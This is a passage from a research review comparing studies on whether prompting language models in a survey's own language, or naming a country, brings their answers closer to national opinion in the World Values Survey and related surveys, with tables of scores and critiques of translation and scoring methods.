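The loss for Arabic was smaller than that average suggests, at 0.016 when the models answered as a person of the country and 0.033 when they answered as an observer. Persian and Turkish, the languages of just two of the countries, had losses of 0.036 to 0.092. However, a separate breakdown by model in the same paper gives an average change of +0.003 across all three languages when the models answered as a person of the country. The evidence for a loss in Arabic is therefore stronger when the models answer as an observer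 than when they answer as a person of the country.

When the models had to imagine being from the country, they declined to answer about 24% of the most sensitive questions in English but only 16% in the national language. The scores in the two languages therefore cover somewhat different sets of answers, which makes them harder to compare. A model that answers more of the difficult questions in Arabic may lose accuracy for that reason.

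The disagreement with AlKhamissi and colleagues is also smaller than it first appears. Their best-known figures exclude the answers that Egyptians and Americans share, which Zahraei and colleagues include. With those answers included, the average effect of Arabic across the four older models is close to zero. Zahraei and colleagues have no comparison country outside the region, so they cannot tell whether Arabic moved the models away from Arab opinion or just made their answers less accurate for any population. They acknowledge this difficulty and do not choose between weaker cultural understanding and weaker command of Arabic as the explanation.

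They did find that Arabic made the models' answers for different Arab countries more alike. The models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic, even though the Arabic prompt still named the country. The spread between countries fell by 33.5% when the models answered as observers and by 15.7% when they answered as nationals. ALLaM, one of the models that specialise in Arabic, lost less of this variation than most (22.6%, compared with 51.9% for Llama 3.1).

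Prompting in Arabic looks more helpful when researchers judge written replies instead of survey answers. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) gave several models 1,623 Arabic prompts, then machine translations of them into English and Chinese. A scoring model rated each reply's cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. Ratings fell outside Arabic for every model except Qwen3-30B. Gemini 3.1, which scored highest in Arabic, dropped from 3.92 to 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese.

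These ratings measure whether a reply suits an Arabic cultural setting, and a model can write such a reply without knowing how Egyptians answer a survey. The scoring model was trained on Arabic text, so the researchers translated the English and Chinese replies into Arabic before scoring them. They report that a human check found the ratings reliable after translation. Still, a model has less reason to assume an Arab reader when the prompt is in English, and this alone may explain some of the drop.

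### Separating the items from the persona

Translating a whole prompt changes the language of both the description of the respondent and the survey question. Asseri and Asseri (2026) separated the two in *Calibrated to Whom?*. They studied JEV, a model trained mainly on English that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text, so there are no refusals to handle or replies to sort.

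Asseri and Asseri used the 2013 edition of the Values Survey Module (VSM), not the World Values Survey. The VSM, by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and Michael Minkov, uses 24 items to measure six cultural dimensions, including individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept that power is unequal. Asseri and Asseri took the items from the official English and Arabic versions and reworded them as questions. They used 12 Saudi and 12 American personas with the same combinations of sex and age group.

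VSM scores include a constant that each researcher chooses, so a model's score for Saudi Arabia is not directly comparable with the published one. Subtracting the American score from the Saudi score removes the constant. Asseri and Asseri then measured how far the difference between JEV's personas followed Hofstede's published difference between the two countries:

share = Σ(d × h) / Σ(h²)

Here d is JEV's difference on a dimension, h is Hofstede's, and the sums run over the six dimensions. A share of 100% means JEV's differences go as far in the published direction as Hofstede's. JEV's share was 87.1% in English and 62.0% in Arabic.

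The difference between the two countries was smaller in Arabic but no less accurate. A second measure also counts movement in other directions. It is 0% when a model reproduces the published differences exactly and 100% when its error is as large as that of a model that shows no national difference. The error was 62.3% in English and 59.9% in Arabic. JEV exaggerated some contrasts in English, and asking in Arabic reduced some of the errors along with the differences.

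To find the source of the drop, the researchers wrote the persona and instructions in one language and the survey items in the other. For this test they used a chat-style prompt, which gave higher shares overall.

| Language of persona and instructions | English items | Arabic items |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Averaged over the rows, translating the items lowered the share by 29.5 points. Translating the persona and instructions lowered it by 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.5.

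On a few items, the difference between JEV's Saudi and American personas changed a great deal with the prompt language. The Saudi personas agreed more strongly that an organisation's rules should not be broken, by 0.54 on a five-point scale in English but only 0.06 in Arabic. On whether to avoid having two bosses, the difference fell from 0.30 in English to zero in Arabic. Being consulted by one's boss was less important to the Saudi personas than to the American ones in English, and more important in Arabic. This unevenness fits the measurement reading better than a general loss of Saudi opinion. However, Asseri and Asseri had only one Arabic translation, so the cause could be its wording or the way JEV processes Arabic.

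Arabic alone was also a poor substitute for naming a nationality. With no persona, switching from English to Arabic moved the answers in the direction of Hofstede's Saudi–American difference on only one of the six dimensions in the main version of the test, and on three or four in the other versions. Random changes would match an average of three.

The study covers one unusual model, and Hofstede's country scores come from unmatched samples, different periods and different versions of the survey, so they are weak evidence of what Saudis think today. As the next step, Asseri and Asseri propose a comparison with Saudi answers in the World Values Survey or the Arab Barometer, which covers Arab countries. Still, like Zahraei and colleagues, they found that a stated nationality changed the answers less in Arabic than in English. This could also explain GPT-3.5's narrower gap in the Egyptian study.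 If its American personas answered more like its Egyptian ones in Arabic, they could agree less with real Americans even though the model represented Egyptians no more accurately. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report how much the two sets of personas differed from each other in either language.

### Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic

AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote their prompts in Modern Standard Arabic but expect Egyptian Arabic to produce better agreement if the model has learned enough of the dialect. They did not test this, and Zahraei and colleagues left dialects to future work.

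El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025), in *NileChat*, put World Values Survey questions to models in Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Their score is the share of survey participants who chose the same option as the model, averaged over the questions. NileChat, a small model they trained on both dialects, scored higher than its base model on most of the 13 groups of questions for each country. However, another model wrote part of NileChat's training text in the voice of 1,200 personas based on Egyptian and Moroccan answers to the World Values Survey, so NileChat had been trained on indirect information about the answers it was tested on. All the models also answered in dialect, so the comparison does not show how using dialect instead of Standard Arabic affects the results.

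A direct test would give the same model the same items in Standard Arabic and in Egyptian Arabic, then compare its answers with survey responses from Egypt and several other Arab countries. Egyptian Arabic is associated with one country far more clearly than Standard Arabic is. If it elicits Egyptian opinion from the model, switching to it should raise agreement with Egypt more than with Morocco or Iraq. If the Egyptian questionnaire was in Standard Arabic, such a gain could not come from matching the wording that respondents heard.

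## Asking in Chinese, German and other survey languages

Languages such as German, Japanese and Korean should give a clearer test than Arabic, because far fewer of the surveyed countries share them. But the main results for languages other than Arabic conflict. In 2023, one model's answers to Russian, Chinese and Turkish prompts did not match the opinions of people who speak those languages. In 2025, prompts in eight survey languages usually raised the alignment score.

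### Russian, Chinese and Turkish in 2023

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied a single model made by Anthropic. Most of its training text was in English, and the human feedback used to train it came mainly from North Americans. The researchers gave the model 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys.

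They calculated the model's response distribution from its token probabilities and measured its similarity to each country's distribution as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. They did this with English prompts that named no country, then repeated it in the three other languages.

When prompted in English, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. In Russian, its answers still resembled American, Canadian and some European opinion more than Russian opinion. The paper shows these comparisons in figures, without a table of scores, so it is hard to tell whether the match with Russian opinion rose slightly, fell or stayed the same. According to the results section, the model's answers did not become more similar to those of each language's speakers. The Russian example supports only the weaker claim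 in the abstract, that the answers did not necessarily become *most* similar to those of the speakers.

The model translated the questions because many of them had no human translation. Native speakers among the researchers rated 100 of its translations on a five-point scale, with averages from 4.62 for Chinese to 4.88 for Turkish. Translations with a high average rating can still include serious errors. One question asks whether people should be able to make statements that call for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to prevent them. In Turkey, 57% of respondents chose prevention, while the model, asked in Turkish, chose free speech. But the Turkish translation uses "should be able to" only for the people. For the government it uses "can prevent", so that half of the question is about what the government does or can do rather than what it should be able to do.

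Another question asks how much a wealthy family matters for getting ahead, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Turkish version opens with a grammatical mistake, and both language versions list "very important" between 1 and 2. The model answered "not important at all" when asked in Turkish. It's hard to treat that answer as evidence of whether the model reflects Turkish opinion.

### Ten countries and eight languages

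Liu and colleagues tested the effect of prompt language on their 144 officially translated questions in countries where everyone had answered in the same language and the models supported it. This left China, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Russia, Vietnam and Brazil, plus three of the twelve Spanish-speaking societies. They scored the models' stated percentages with the Wasserstein measure.

The table shows the average scores of all the models when the prompt named no country. The last column is a count from the paper's results for individual models.

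| Country | English | Survey language | Gain | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.8093 | 0.8370 | +0.028 | 8 of 8 |
| China | 0.8124 | 0.8365 | +0.024 | 8 of 8 |
| Japan | 0.8417 | 0.8643 | +0.023 | 8 of 8 |
| Germany | 0.8408 | 0.8608 | +0.020 | 7 of 8 |
| Russia | 0.8593 | 0.8772 | +0.018 | 6 of 8 |
| Brazil | 0.8544 | 0.8704 | +0.016 | 7 of 8 |
| South Korea | 0.8458 | 0.8536 | +0.008 | 6 of 8 |
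| Argentina | 0.8597 | 0.8674 | +0.008 | 6 of 8 |
| Chile | 0.8810 | 0.8874 | +0.006 | 5 of 8 |
| Uruguay | 0.8633 | 0.8640 | +0.001 | 3 of 8 |

The paper gives the number of models as seven, but it lists eight and has results for eight. Its main result is that the survey language helped in over 82% of 240 cases, a total that also implies eight models (8 models × 10 countries × 3 kinds of prompt). One kind of prompt named no country, another had a country instruction, and the third had a country instruction and five examples of how people in that country had answered other questions. Two-thirds of the cases therefore show what language adds when the prompt already specifies the country.

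The score rose in 64 (80%) of the 80 cases where the prompt language was the only cue to a country. That is close to the headline figure, but it includes rises of any size, and only 28 of the 64 were statistically significant at the 5% level when tested individually. The 80 cases are also not independent, because the same models answered the same questions each time. The evidence for a gain is good for Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, where all eight models' scores rose, and weak for Korean and Spanish.

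The choice of worked examples could have affected the comparison. For most countries, the paper lists different questions for the five worked examples from those in the standard English prompt, and it does not make clear which set the translated prompts used when they named no country. Different examples probably did not produce the gains, because Japan's list is identical to the English one and Japan had one of the largest gains.

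### Where the survey language added little

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest of the eight models, and using the survey language often made little difference to its score. With no country named, it scored 0.8826 for Germany in English and 0.8801 in German. It also scored slightly lower in the survey language for Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. For China, its score rose from 0.8348 in English to 0.8601 in Chinese. But when the prompt told it to answer as someone from China, its scores in the two languages were nearly the same, at 0.8953 in English and 0.8979 in Chinese.

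Liu and colleagues suggest that the gains for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay were small because many countries share Spanish, so a Spanish prompt may lead a model to express an average of Spanish-speaking opinion. This is plausible, but they don't score the Spanish answers against such an average, and the other languages don't fit this explanation well. Chinese and Russian prompts raised the scores for China and Russia, even though Wave 7 also had Chinese questionnaires in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore and Malaysia, and Russian ones in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Only South Korea was surveyed in Korean, yet Korean prompts raised its score as little as Spanish prompts raised Argentina's.

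The size of the gains may also depend on the English scores. Vietnam and China had the lowest scores in English and the largest gains, while Chile had the highest English score and one of the smallest gains. A model that already matches a sample well has less room to improve. Some of this pattern also comes from how the gain is calculated, because an English score that is too low by chance makes the gain look too large.

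The paper scores Chinese answers only against China, German answers only against Germany, and so on, so any of these gains could also extend to other countries. The paper's advice to use the target language for opinion questions therefore rests on higher scores that may not reflect a move towards the target country's views in particular.

### Official questionnaires in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish

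In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) also used the official World Values Survey questionnaires, to study whether models imitate all countries equally well. To test the effect of prompt language, they compared English prompts with prompts in the country's own language for 27 countries where Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English is a main language. They tested eight models with openly available weights and between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

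Each prompt described a group of people by country and two other facts, such as sex and age or education and income. The persona, instructions and question were in the same language. The researchers compared the model's token probabilities with real answers from that group. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (not its square root). It covers 160 questions in 11 subject areas, with each area weighted equally.

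Asking in the country's own language generally raised the scores, though only modestly for Chinese. Most models scored higher in Arabic and Spanish, but Meta's two Llama 3 models scored lower in Arabic, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored lower in Spanish. Llama 3's losses in Arabic are consistent with those AlKhamissi and colleagues had found for the older LLaMA-2.

A higher average score did not always mean more equal scores across countries. Jian and colleagues measured inequality with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean. For four models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the gains were spread fairly evenly, and inequality fell or stayed about the same. For the other four, the gains went mainly to certain language groups, which took over the advantage English-speaking countries had held. With prompts in each country's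 main language, the coefficient was 0.023 for Mistral-7B but 0.104 for Qwen2.5-3B.

The most striking example is a question that forces a choice between freedom and security. In the survey, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. When told in English to answer as people from Jordan, Qwen2.5-72B put all its probability on freedom. In Arabic, it put 79.2% on security. On these figures, switching from English to Arabic raises the score for the question from 0.24 to 0.98.

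Much of that jump comes from using token probabilities. They are so concentrated on one answer that, on a two-option question, a change in wording that switches the model's answer can move the score almost from one end of the scale to the other. Jian and colleagues also picked Jordan for this example because its opinion differs so sharply from American opinion. The case shows that Arabic can bring a model much closer to an Arab country on a single question, but not how often that happens. The results also have the same gap as those of Liu and colleagues, since they include no scores comparing Arabic answers with opinion in countries where people speak other languages.

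### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Durmus and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Jian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,203 Pew, 353 WVS | 144 WVS | 160 WVS |
| Models | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Translation of questions | by the model | official | official |
| Country named with the survey language | no | in two of three kinds of prompt | always |
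| Model's distribution | token probabilities | stated percentages | token probabilities |
| Basis of score | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |

The findings conflict partly because the papers used different tests. The Russian result in Durmus and colleagues concerns which country the model's answers resembled most, while Liu and colleagues asked whether the score for one country rose. A model's score for a country can rise while its answers still resemble another country's more. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.8174 in English to 0.8498 in Chinese, but its English score for the United States was 0.8972. Unless its score for the United States fell steeply when the questions were in Chinese, its Chinese answers were still closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion.

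The choice of countries explains little of the difference between the two studies. Russia and China appear in both, and in the later one Russia gained 0.018 and China 0.024. Turkey appears only in the earlier study. There is no positive result for Turkish to compare with the earlier finding, and Zahraei and colleagues found that much newer models agreed less with Turkish respondents when prompted in Turkish than in English.

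How researchers obtain and score a distribution cannot be the whole explanation either. Jian and colleagues used token probabilities and a measure closely related to the one used in 2023, and most of their models still gained. But these choices could have made a gain harder to detect in 2023. Asked in English to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, Anthropic's model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. The share of people who chose it was 41.2% in the United States and 83.08% in Russia. When answers are that lopsided, a modest shift towards Russian opinion would barely change the score.

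Prompt language may also affect stated percentages in a way specific to them, because they are forecasts about people. When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese how "humans may respond", a model could reasonably have taken that to mean people in China. To isolate this effect, researchers would have to use both methods on the same models in both languages. Jian and colleagues compared their token probabilities with 100 sampled replies per prompt and found close agreement, but they used English prompts.

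The effect of translation is harder to separate from the other differences between the studies. The two later studies used the official wording and found gains, while the 2023 study used the model's own wording and found none. GPT-3.5 agreed more with Egyptians in Arabic when AlKhamissi and colleagues gave it edited machine translations, so a gain doesn't require an official translation. But an official translation could also produce a gain by giving the model the same altered wording that respondents were given, as with the Vietnamese item on working mothers. None of the three studies compares official and machine translations of the same questions.

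The questions may matter as much as their translation. Many in the 2023 set concern politics or particular countries, and some depend on where the respondent lives. One is whether the economic problems of Greece and Italy threaten "your country". With no country named, the model's response covered the European Union, then countries outside it, and ended with a minor threat to "other nations". A Russian respondent would have answered about Russia. Liu and colleagues removed questions that require a nationality, so the model did not also have to infer which country a question in Russian was about.

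The strongest evidence concerns differences between models. Liu and colleagues used the same questions, translations, countries and score for every model. With no country named in the prompt, the average gain from using the survey language across the ten countries ranged from 0.003 for GPT-3.5 and Aya-23 to 0.037 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5's score fell in four of the ten countries, so anyone who had tested only that model might well have concluded, as in 2023, that using the survey language does not help.

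Newer models do not always gain more from switching from English. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 0.026 on average and improved for all ten countries, while GPT-5 gained 0.009 and improved for six. But GPT-5 already averaged 0.873 in English, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.840 in English and only reached 0.877 after the switch. A small gain can therefore mean that a model handles the other language poorly, as may be true of GPT-3.5, or that it already did well in English.

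Model size has a similarly uneven effect. Liu and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen2.5 and concluded that prompt language works better on larger ones. When the prompt named no country, this was roughly true for Chinese, which lowered the scores of the two smallest versions and raised those of the other four. But German lowered the scores of four of the six, including the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

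More training text in a language also seems to help. Jian and colleagues compared Llama 2 with versions given further training in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average agreement rose for all six language groups, although among the Arab countries the change ranged from a fall of about 1.2% for Jordan to a rise of 3.4% for Morocco. Because those languages include Russian and Turkish, a shortage of training text is a reasonable explanation for part of the 2023 result. None of these studies tested the 2023 questions and translations on a model with a stronger command of the languages, so they can't confirm this explanation.

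## Changing the language compared with naming the country

A researcher who wants a model to answer like Turkish respondents can ask in Turkish, or ask in English and tell the model to answer as a Turkish person. The two methods change the answers by similar amounts, but naming the country usually brings the answers closer to the national sample. It is less clear whether doing both helps further, because studies that measure agreement in different ways reach different conclusions.

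### Four forms of the same question

*LLMs and Cultural Values* compares the two methods directly. Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers gave ten models from American, Chinese and European companies 39 World Values Survey items and the 24 items of the Values Survey Module (VSM). They paired each of eleven languages with one country: Arabic with Egypt, Chinese with China, Dutch with the Netherlands, English with the United States, German with Germany, Hindi with India, Japanese with Japan, Persian with Iran, Portuguese with Brazil, Russian with Russia, and Turkish with Turkey. They started from the official translations for the World Values Survey items, and native speakers checked the finished prompts.

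The models received every item in four forms:

- in the survey language, with no perspective
- in the survey language, with an instruction to reply from the perspective of a human
- in the survey language, with an instruction to reply from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person
- in English, with the same country instruction

Twelve runs of each form gave 332,640 replies (10 models × 4 forms × 11 countries × 63 items × 12 runs).

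The researchers excluded the prompt form that specifies no perspective from their analysis of agreement because some models kept switching between answering as people and answering as machines. When asked how important leisure time was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", on the grounds that an AI needs no leisure. In the results below, "language alone" means the form that asks for a human perspective. Someone who asks a question in Turkish without requesting that perspective may get different answers.

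### Similar movement, less agreement

The researchers measured how far the answers moved by calculating the coefficient of variation of the average answers across the eleven countries. They used correlations to measure agreement, either across countries for one item or across items for one country.

| Average result | Language alone | Language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
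| Variation across countries, WVS items | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Variation across countries, VSM items | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Correlation across countries, WVS items | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Correlation across countries, VSM dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Correlation across items, WVS | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The national samples had a variation of 0.21 on the World Values Survey items, so the models' answers differed between countries nearly as much as people's do. On the VSM, changing only the language changed the answers more than naming the country in English did. But the correlation with human scores was 0.10 for language alone and 0.53 for the country instruction in English, so most of the change caused by language had little to do with how the countries differ.

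On some items, changing the prompt language changed the answers substantially without reproducing the survey's differences between countries. For the statement "It is not important for me to know about science in my daily life", the variation was 0.22 in the national averages, 0.42 in the models' answers when only the language changed, and 0.17 when English prompts named the country. Across countries, the answers for language alone correlated slightly negatively with the survey results (−0.10). The correlations for language alone were much higher on casual sex (0.62), the importance of religion (0.55) and sex before marriage (0.54), all topics on which countries differ widely.

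The VSM dimensions show a similar contrast. Naming the country in English instead of changing the language raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.78 for individualism and from −0.04 to 0.62 for power distance. For uncertainty avoidance, which measures how threatening people find ambiguity, it rose only from 0.19 to 0.35.

Each of these correlations is based on at most eleven countries. With so few, two unrelated sets of scores will correlate at 0.60 or more, positively or negatively, about one time in twenty. The paper reports no significance tests, and the correlation for a single item is weak evidence. For all ten models, on both questionnaires, English with a country instruction gave a higher average correlation than changing the language alone, which is more persuasive.

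For example, respondents rate the importance of religion from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"). The table gives the survey average and the average answer of the ten models for this question.

| Country | Survey | Language alone | Language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1.03 | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Turkey | 1.52 | 2.72 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
| India | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.76 | 1.27 |
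| Russia | 2.46 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.40 |
| Germany | 2.73 | 2.71 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| China | 3.25 | 3.43 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| Average gap, all 11 countries | – | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Overall, the models rated religion as more important when prompted in Arabic than in Chinese, as in the surveys. Individual models could reverse this order. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 3.50 in Arabic and 3.00 in Chinese, where a higher score means religion is less important. Answers in Turkish and Hindi were more than a point less religious than those of Turks and Indians, and naming the country removed most of that error.

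Naming the country overshot for Germany, where changing only the prompt language gave an almost exact match. Naming the country can also introduce a stereotype. Only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work as an important quality for children to learn, the lowest share among the eleven countries. The models chose it in 51% of replies when asked in Japanese, but in 72% when the Japanese prompt also named the country and in 73% when an English prompt named it. When asked to reply as a Russian, Llama 3.1 began several replies with "Comrade".

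### Every language against every country

The researchers calculated correlations across items between the answers to each kind of prompt and each of the eleven national samples, so they could check whether Turkish prompts bring a model closer to Turkey in particular. They used 23 of the World Values Survey items, leaving out those with little variation, and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling does not remove patterns that most countries share, so every correlation below partly reflects them.

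English prompts with a human perspective provide the baseline for the gain from each country's own language:

gain for India = 0.25 − (−0.03) = 0.28

The same subtraction gives gains of 0.20 for Turkey, 0.17 for Egypt, 0.15 for Iran and 0.14 for China, gains of 0.05 or less for Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil, and losses of 0.05 for Germany and 0.07 for Russia. The average gain for the ten countries is 0.09, so changing the language alone helped on this measure, mainly where the English answers had matched the sample worst.

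But the gains were not specific to the country. The next table shows how well responses to prompts in five languages matched four of the samples when no prompt named a country.

| National sample | English | Arabic | Hindi | Persian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
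| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Arabic prompts matched the Turkish sample better than Turkish prompts did, and Hindi prompts matched the Iranian sample better than Persian ones. Each of the four languages raised the correlation with the samples from all four countries. However, the correlation with the American sample fell from 0.82 in English to about 0.70 in all four languages, and the correlation with the German sample fell by a similar amount.

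The samples from Egypt, Iran and Turkey resemble one another, and India's is fairly similar, so a real move towards one should also raise agreement with the others. But a model whose answers became somewhat more religious and traditional in all four languages would produce the same table without having learned anything specific to Turkey. Such a shift is weaker than what the population reading predicts, but it is more than random error from poor language skills, which would be unlikely to raise agreement with these four samples so consistently.

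Prompting in Russian failed more clearly, since the Russian sample correlated less with answers to Russian prompts (0.23) than with answers to English (0.30) or Hindi (0.41) prompts.

### The pull towards four countries

The answers matched Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan best in every prompt language. With no country named, the correlations with those four samples, averaged over all eleven languages, ranged from 0.68 to 0.75. The next highest was 0.35, for Brazil. Answers to Turkish prompts correlated at 0.69 with the American sample and 0.28 with the Turkish one.

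When English prompts told the models to reply as a Turkish person, their answers still matched those from the United States more closely than those from Turkey, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.32. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen and the French model Mistral Large showed the same tendency as the American models.

Asking in English for an Arab perspective was the one exception. It lowered the correlation with each of the four countries to below 0.50 and raised the correlation with Egypt to 0.48. It also raised the correlation with Iran to 0.67, compared with 0.42 when the models were told to reply as an Iranian.

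The four favoured samples correlate strongly with one another, so a model whose answers resemble one of them will agree with the others too. The models' answers still differed from American and Japanese opinion on some items. In 98% of replies they put protecting the environment before economic growth, whereas more than half of the respondents in the United States, Japan, Russia and Egypt put the economy first. Averaged over countries and prompts, the models rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 8.7 on a ten-point scale. The survey average was 4.6, and even Germany's was 7.9.

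### Adding the survey language to a country instruction

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, combining the survey language with a country instruction mostly did not work best, although the two may each carry some information. On the correlations across countries, English with a country instruction did better than the survey language with a country instruction for all ten models on both questionnaires. Asseri and Asseri's test of JEV fits this result, since the differences between its Saudi and American personas were smaller in Arabic than in English.

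The result differs for correlations across items, where adding the survey language to the country instruction raised the average correlation from 0.55 to 0.57. The correlation rose for five countries, most for India (0.13), Turkey (0.11) and China (0.10), and less for Japan and Brazil. It fell for five others, most for Egypt and Russia (0.07 each). The two prompts are the same for the United States, but their results still differed by 0.01, so an average difference of 0.02 means little.

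The researchers conclude that models learn and retrieve knowledge of cultural differences more effectively in English. Differences in wording could also explain the result. In English, the eleven prompts for an item differ only in the nationality they name. When each prompt is in a different language, the whole question differs, and any quirk in one translation, or in how the model handles it, shifts that country relative to the other ten. This disturbs a correlation across countries, whereas in a correlation across items, a quirk in one question affects only one of 23 answers. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

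Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that using the survey language usually raised a model's score even when the prompt already named the country. This conflicts less with the other study than it seems to, because they scored each country separately. That measure is closest to the other study's correlations across items, which also rose slightly. They did not test whether models ordered countries correctly on each question, which is the test where English had a clear advantage in the other study. Of the five countries in both studies, Brazil, China and Japan had better scores in both when the language was added. For Germany and Russia, adding it helped on average in one study and hurt in the other.

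The remaining differences could easily account for a gain of one or two hundredths. Liu and colleagues' distance score can rise because the stated percentages become flatter or shift along the scale, changes that don't affect a correlation. They also had models estimate how people respond, while the models here gave one answer in the role of a person. They used 144 questions, compared with 23 here. The researchers had chosen ten of those 23 because countries disagree about them so much.

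### Role play and forecasts

A prompt can name a country without asking the model to play a role. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of naming a country, using 101 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey and four newer models. The user could mention where they come from ("I am from Kenya"), tell the model to answer as if it were from Kenya, or ask how someone from Kenya would answer. A fourth prompt used the survey language and named no country.

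The researchers tested 13 pairs of a language and a country. They paired Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, and English with Britain, Kenya and the United States. French went with Canada, Hindi with India, Russian with Russia and Chinese with China. They compared each answer with the people interviewed in that language in that country. The model's answer in English with no country named was the baseline:

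gain = distance from the English answer to the sample − distance from the new answer to the sample

For ordered options, the distance is the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A positive gain means the prompt moved the model's answers closer to the sample's.

| Model | Language alone | User's country | Role play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
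| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Switching only the language changed the answers of three of the four models a good deal, but moved them slightly further from the answers of the language's speakers. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.137 on average, for a gain of −0.005. When the researchers asked it for a forecast, its answers moved by 0.261 and the gain was 0.073. A gain cannot exceed the movement that produced it, and in the forecast a little over a quarter of the movement (0.073/0.261) was net progress towards the samples.

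Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which the three country prompts had almost the same effect. Forecasting beat role play in all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful, because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions in the forecasting condition, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

The scoring may favour prompts that ask for a prediction. When a model gives one answer to a question with ordered options, its distance from a sample is smallest if it picks the median respondent's answer. Asking a model to predict how someone from Kenya would answer is close to asking for that median answer. The prompt in which the user mentions their country is closest to ordinary use, and it produced much smaller gains.

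All the prompts for a country were in its survey language, so the study does not show whether a forecast works better in English. Zahraei and colleagues varied the language of a forecast and found that Arabic, Persian and Turkish lowered agreement. The two results suggest trying a forecast in English first, at least for those languages.

### What a shared language cannot distinguish

When a Spanish prompt names no country, the model's answer has to represent Argentina, Colombia and Mexico at once. If typical answers in those three countries were 1, 2 and 3 on a four-point scale, the model's answer could match only one of them. Wedgwood and colleagues compared answers to prompts that named no country with those of everyone interviewed in the same language, so failing to match individual countries does not lower those scores. The failure matters only to someone who wants the model to represent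 one of the countries.

Naming the country in Arabic helped considerably. The average gain from a forecast across Egypt, Jordan and Morocco was 0.121 for Gemini, 0.114 for GPT-5.4, 0.088 for Qwen and 0.036 for Claude. Jordan had the largest gain of all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. The researchers list only Colombia among the Spanish-speaking countries as having consistently high gains.

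These gains do not prove that the models can distinguish Jordan from Morocco, because one general idea of Arab opinion could raise the scores for both. Zahraei and colleagues found that models often gave identical answers for all the Arab countries when asked in Arabic. GPT-5.4's forecasts also contain errors about particular countries. The model predicted that Argentina and Colombia would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but their samples are less optimistic than average. It predicted that Morocco would be less optimistic than average, but its sample is slightly more optimistic.

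The comparison is cleanest in English because the baseline is already in English, so translation cannot affect the result. Kenya was among the countries that gained most from a forecast. For GPT-5.4, Britain gained only 0.010 and the United States 0.025. An English prompt with no country named evidently produced answers much closer to British and American opinion than to Kenyan opinion, and only naming the country could correct that.

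When a model's answers are already close to a sample, naming the country can move them further away. Qwen's forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the samples than its English answers had been. About a quarter of the answers improved and 40% got worse, and those that got worse were often on trust, corruption and democracy. The models did best on religion, as in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They were weaker on institutions, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

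Jais-2-8B-Chat, a model that specialises in Arabic, did not do better. Its forecasts for the three Arab countries had an average gain of −0.022. It is probably much smaller than the four general models, so its size may matter more than its specialisation.

### Moral differences between countries

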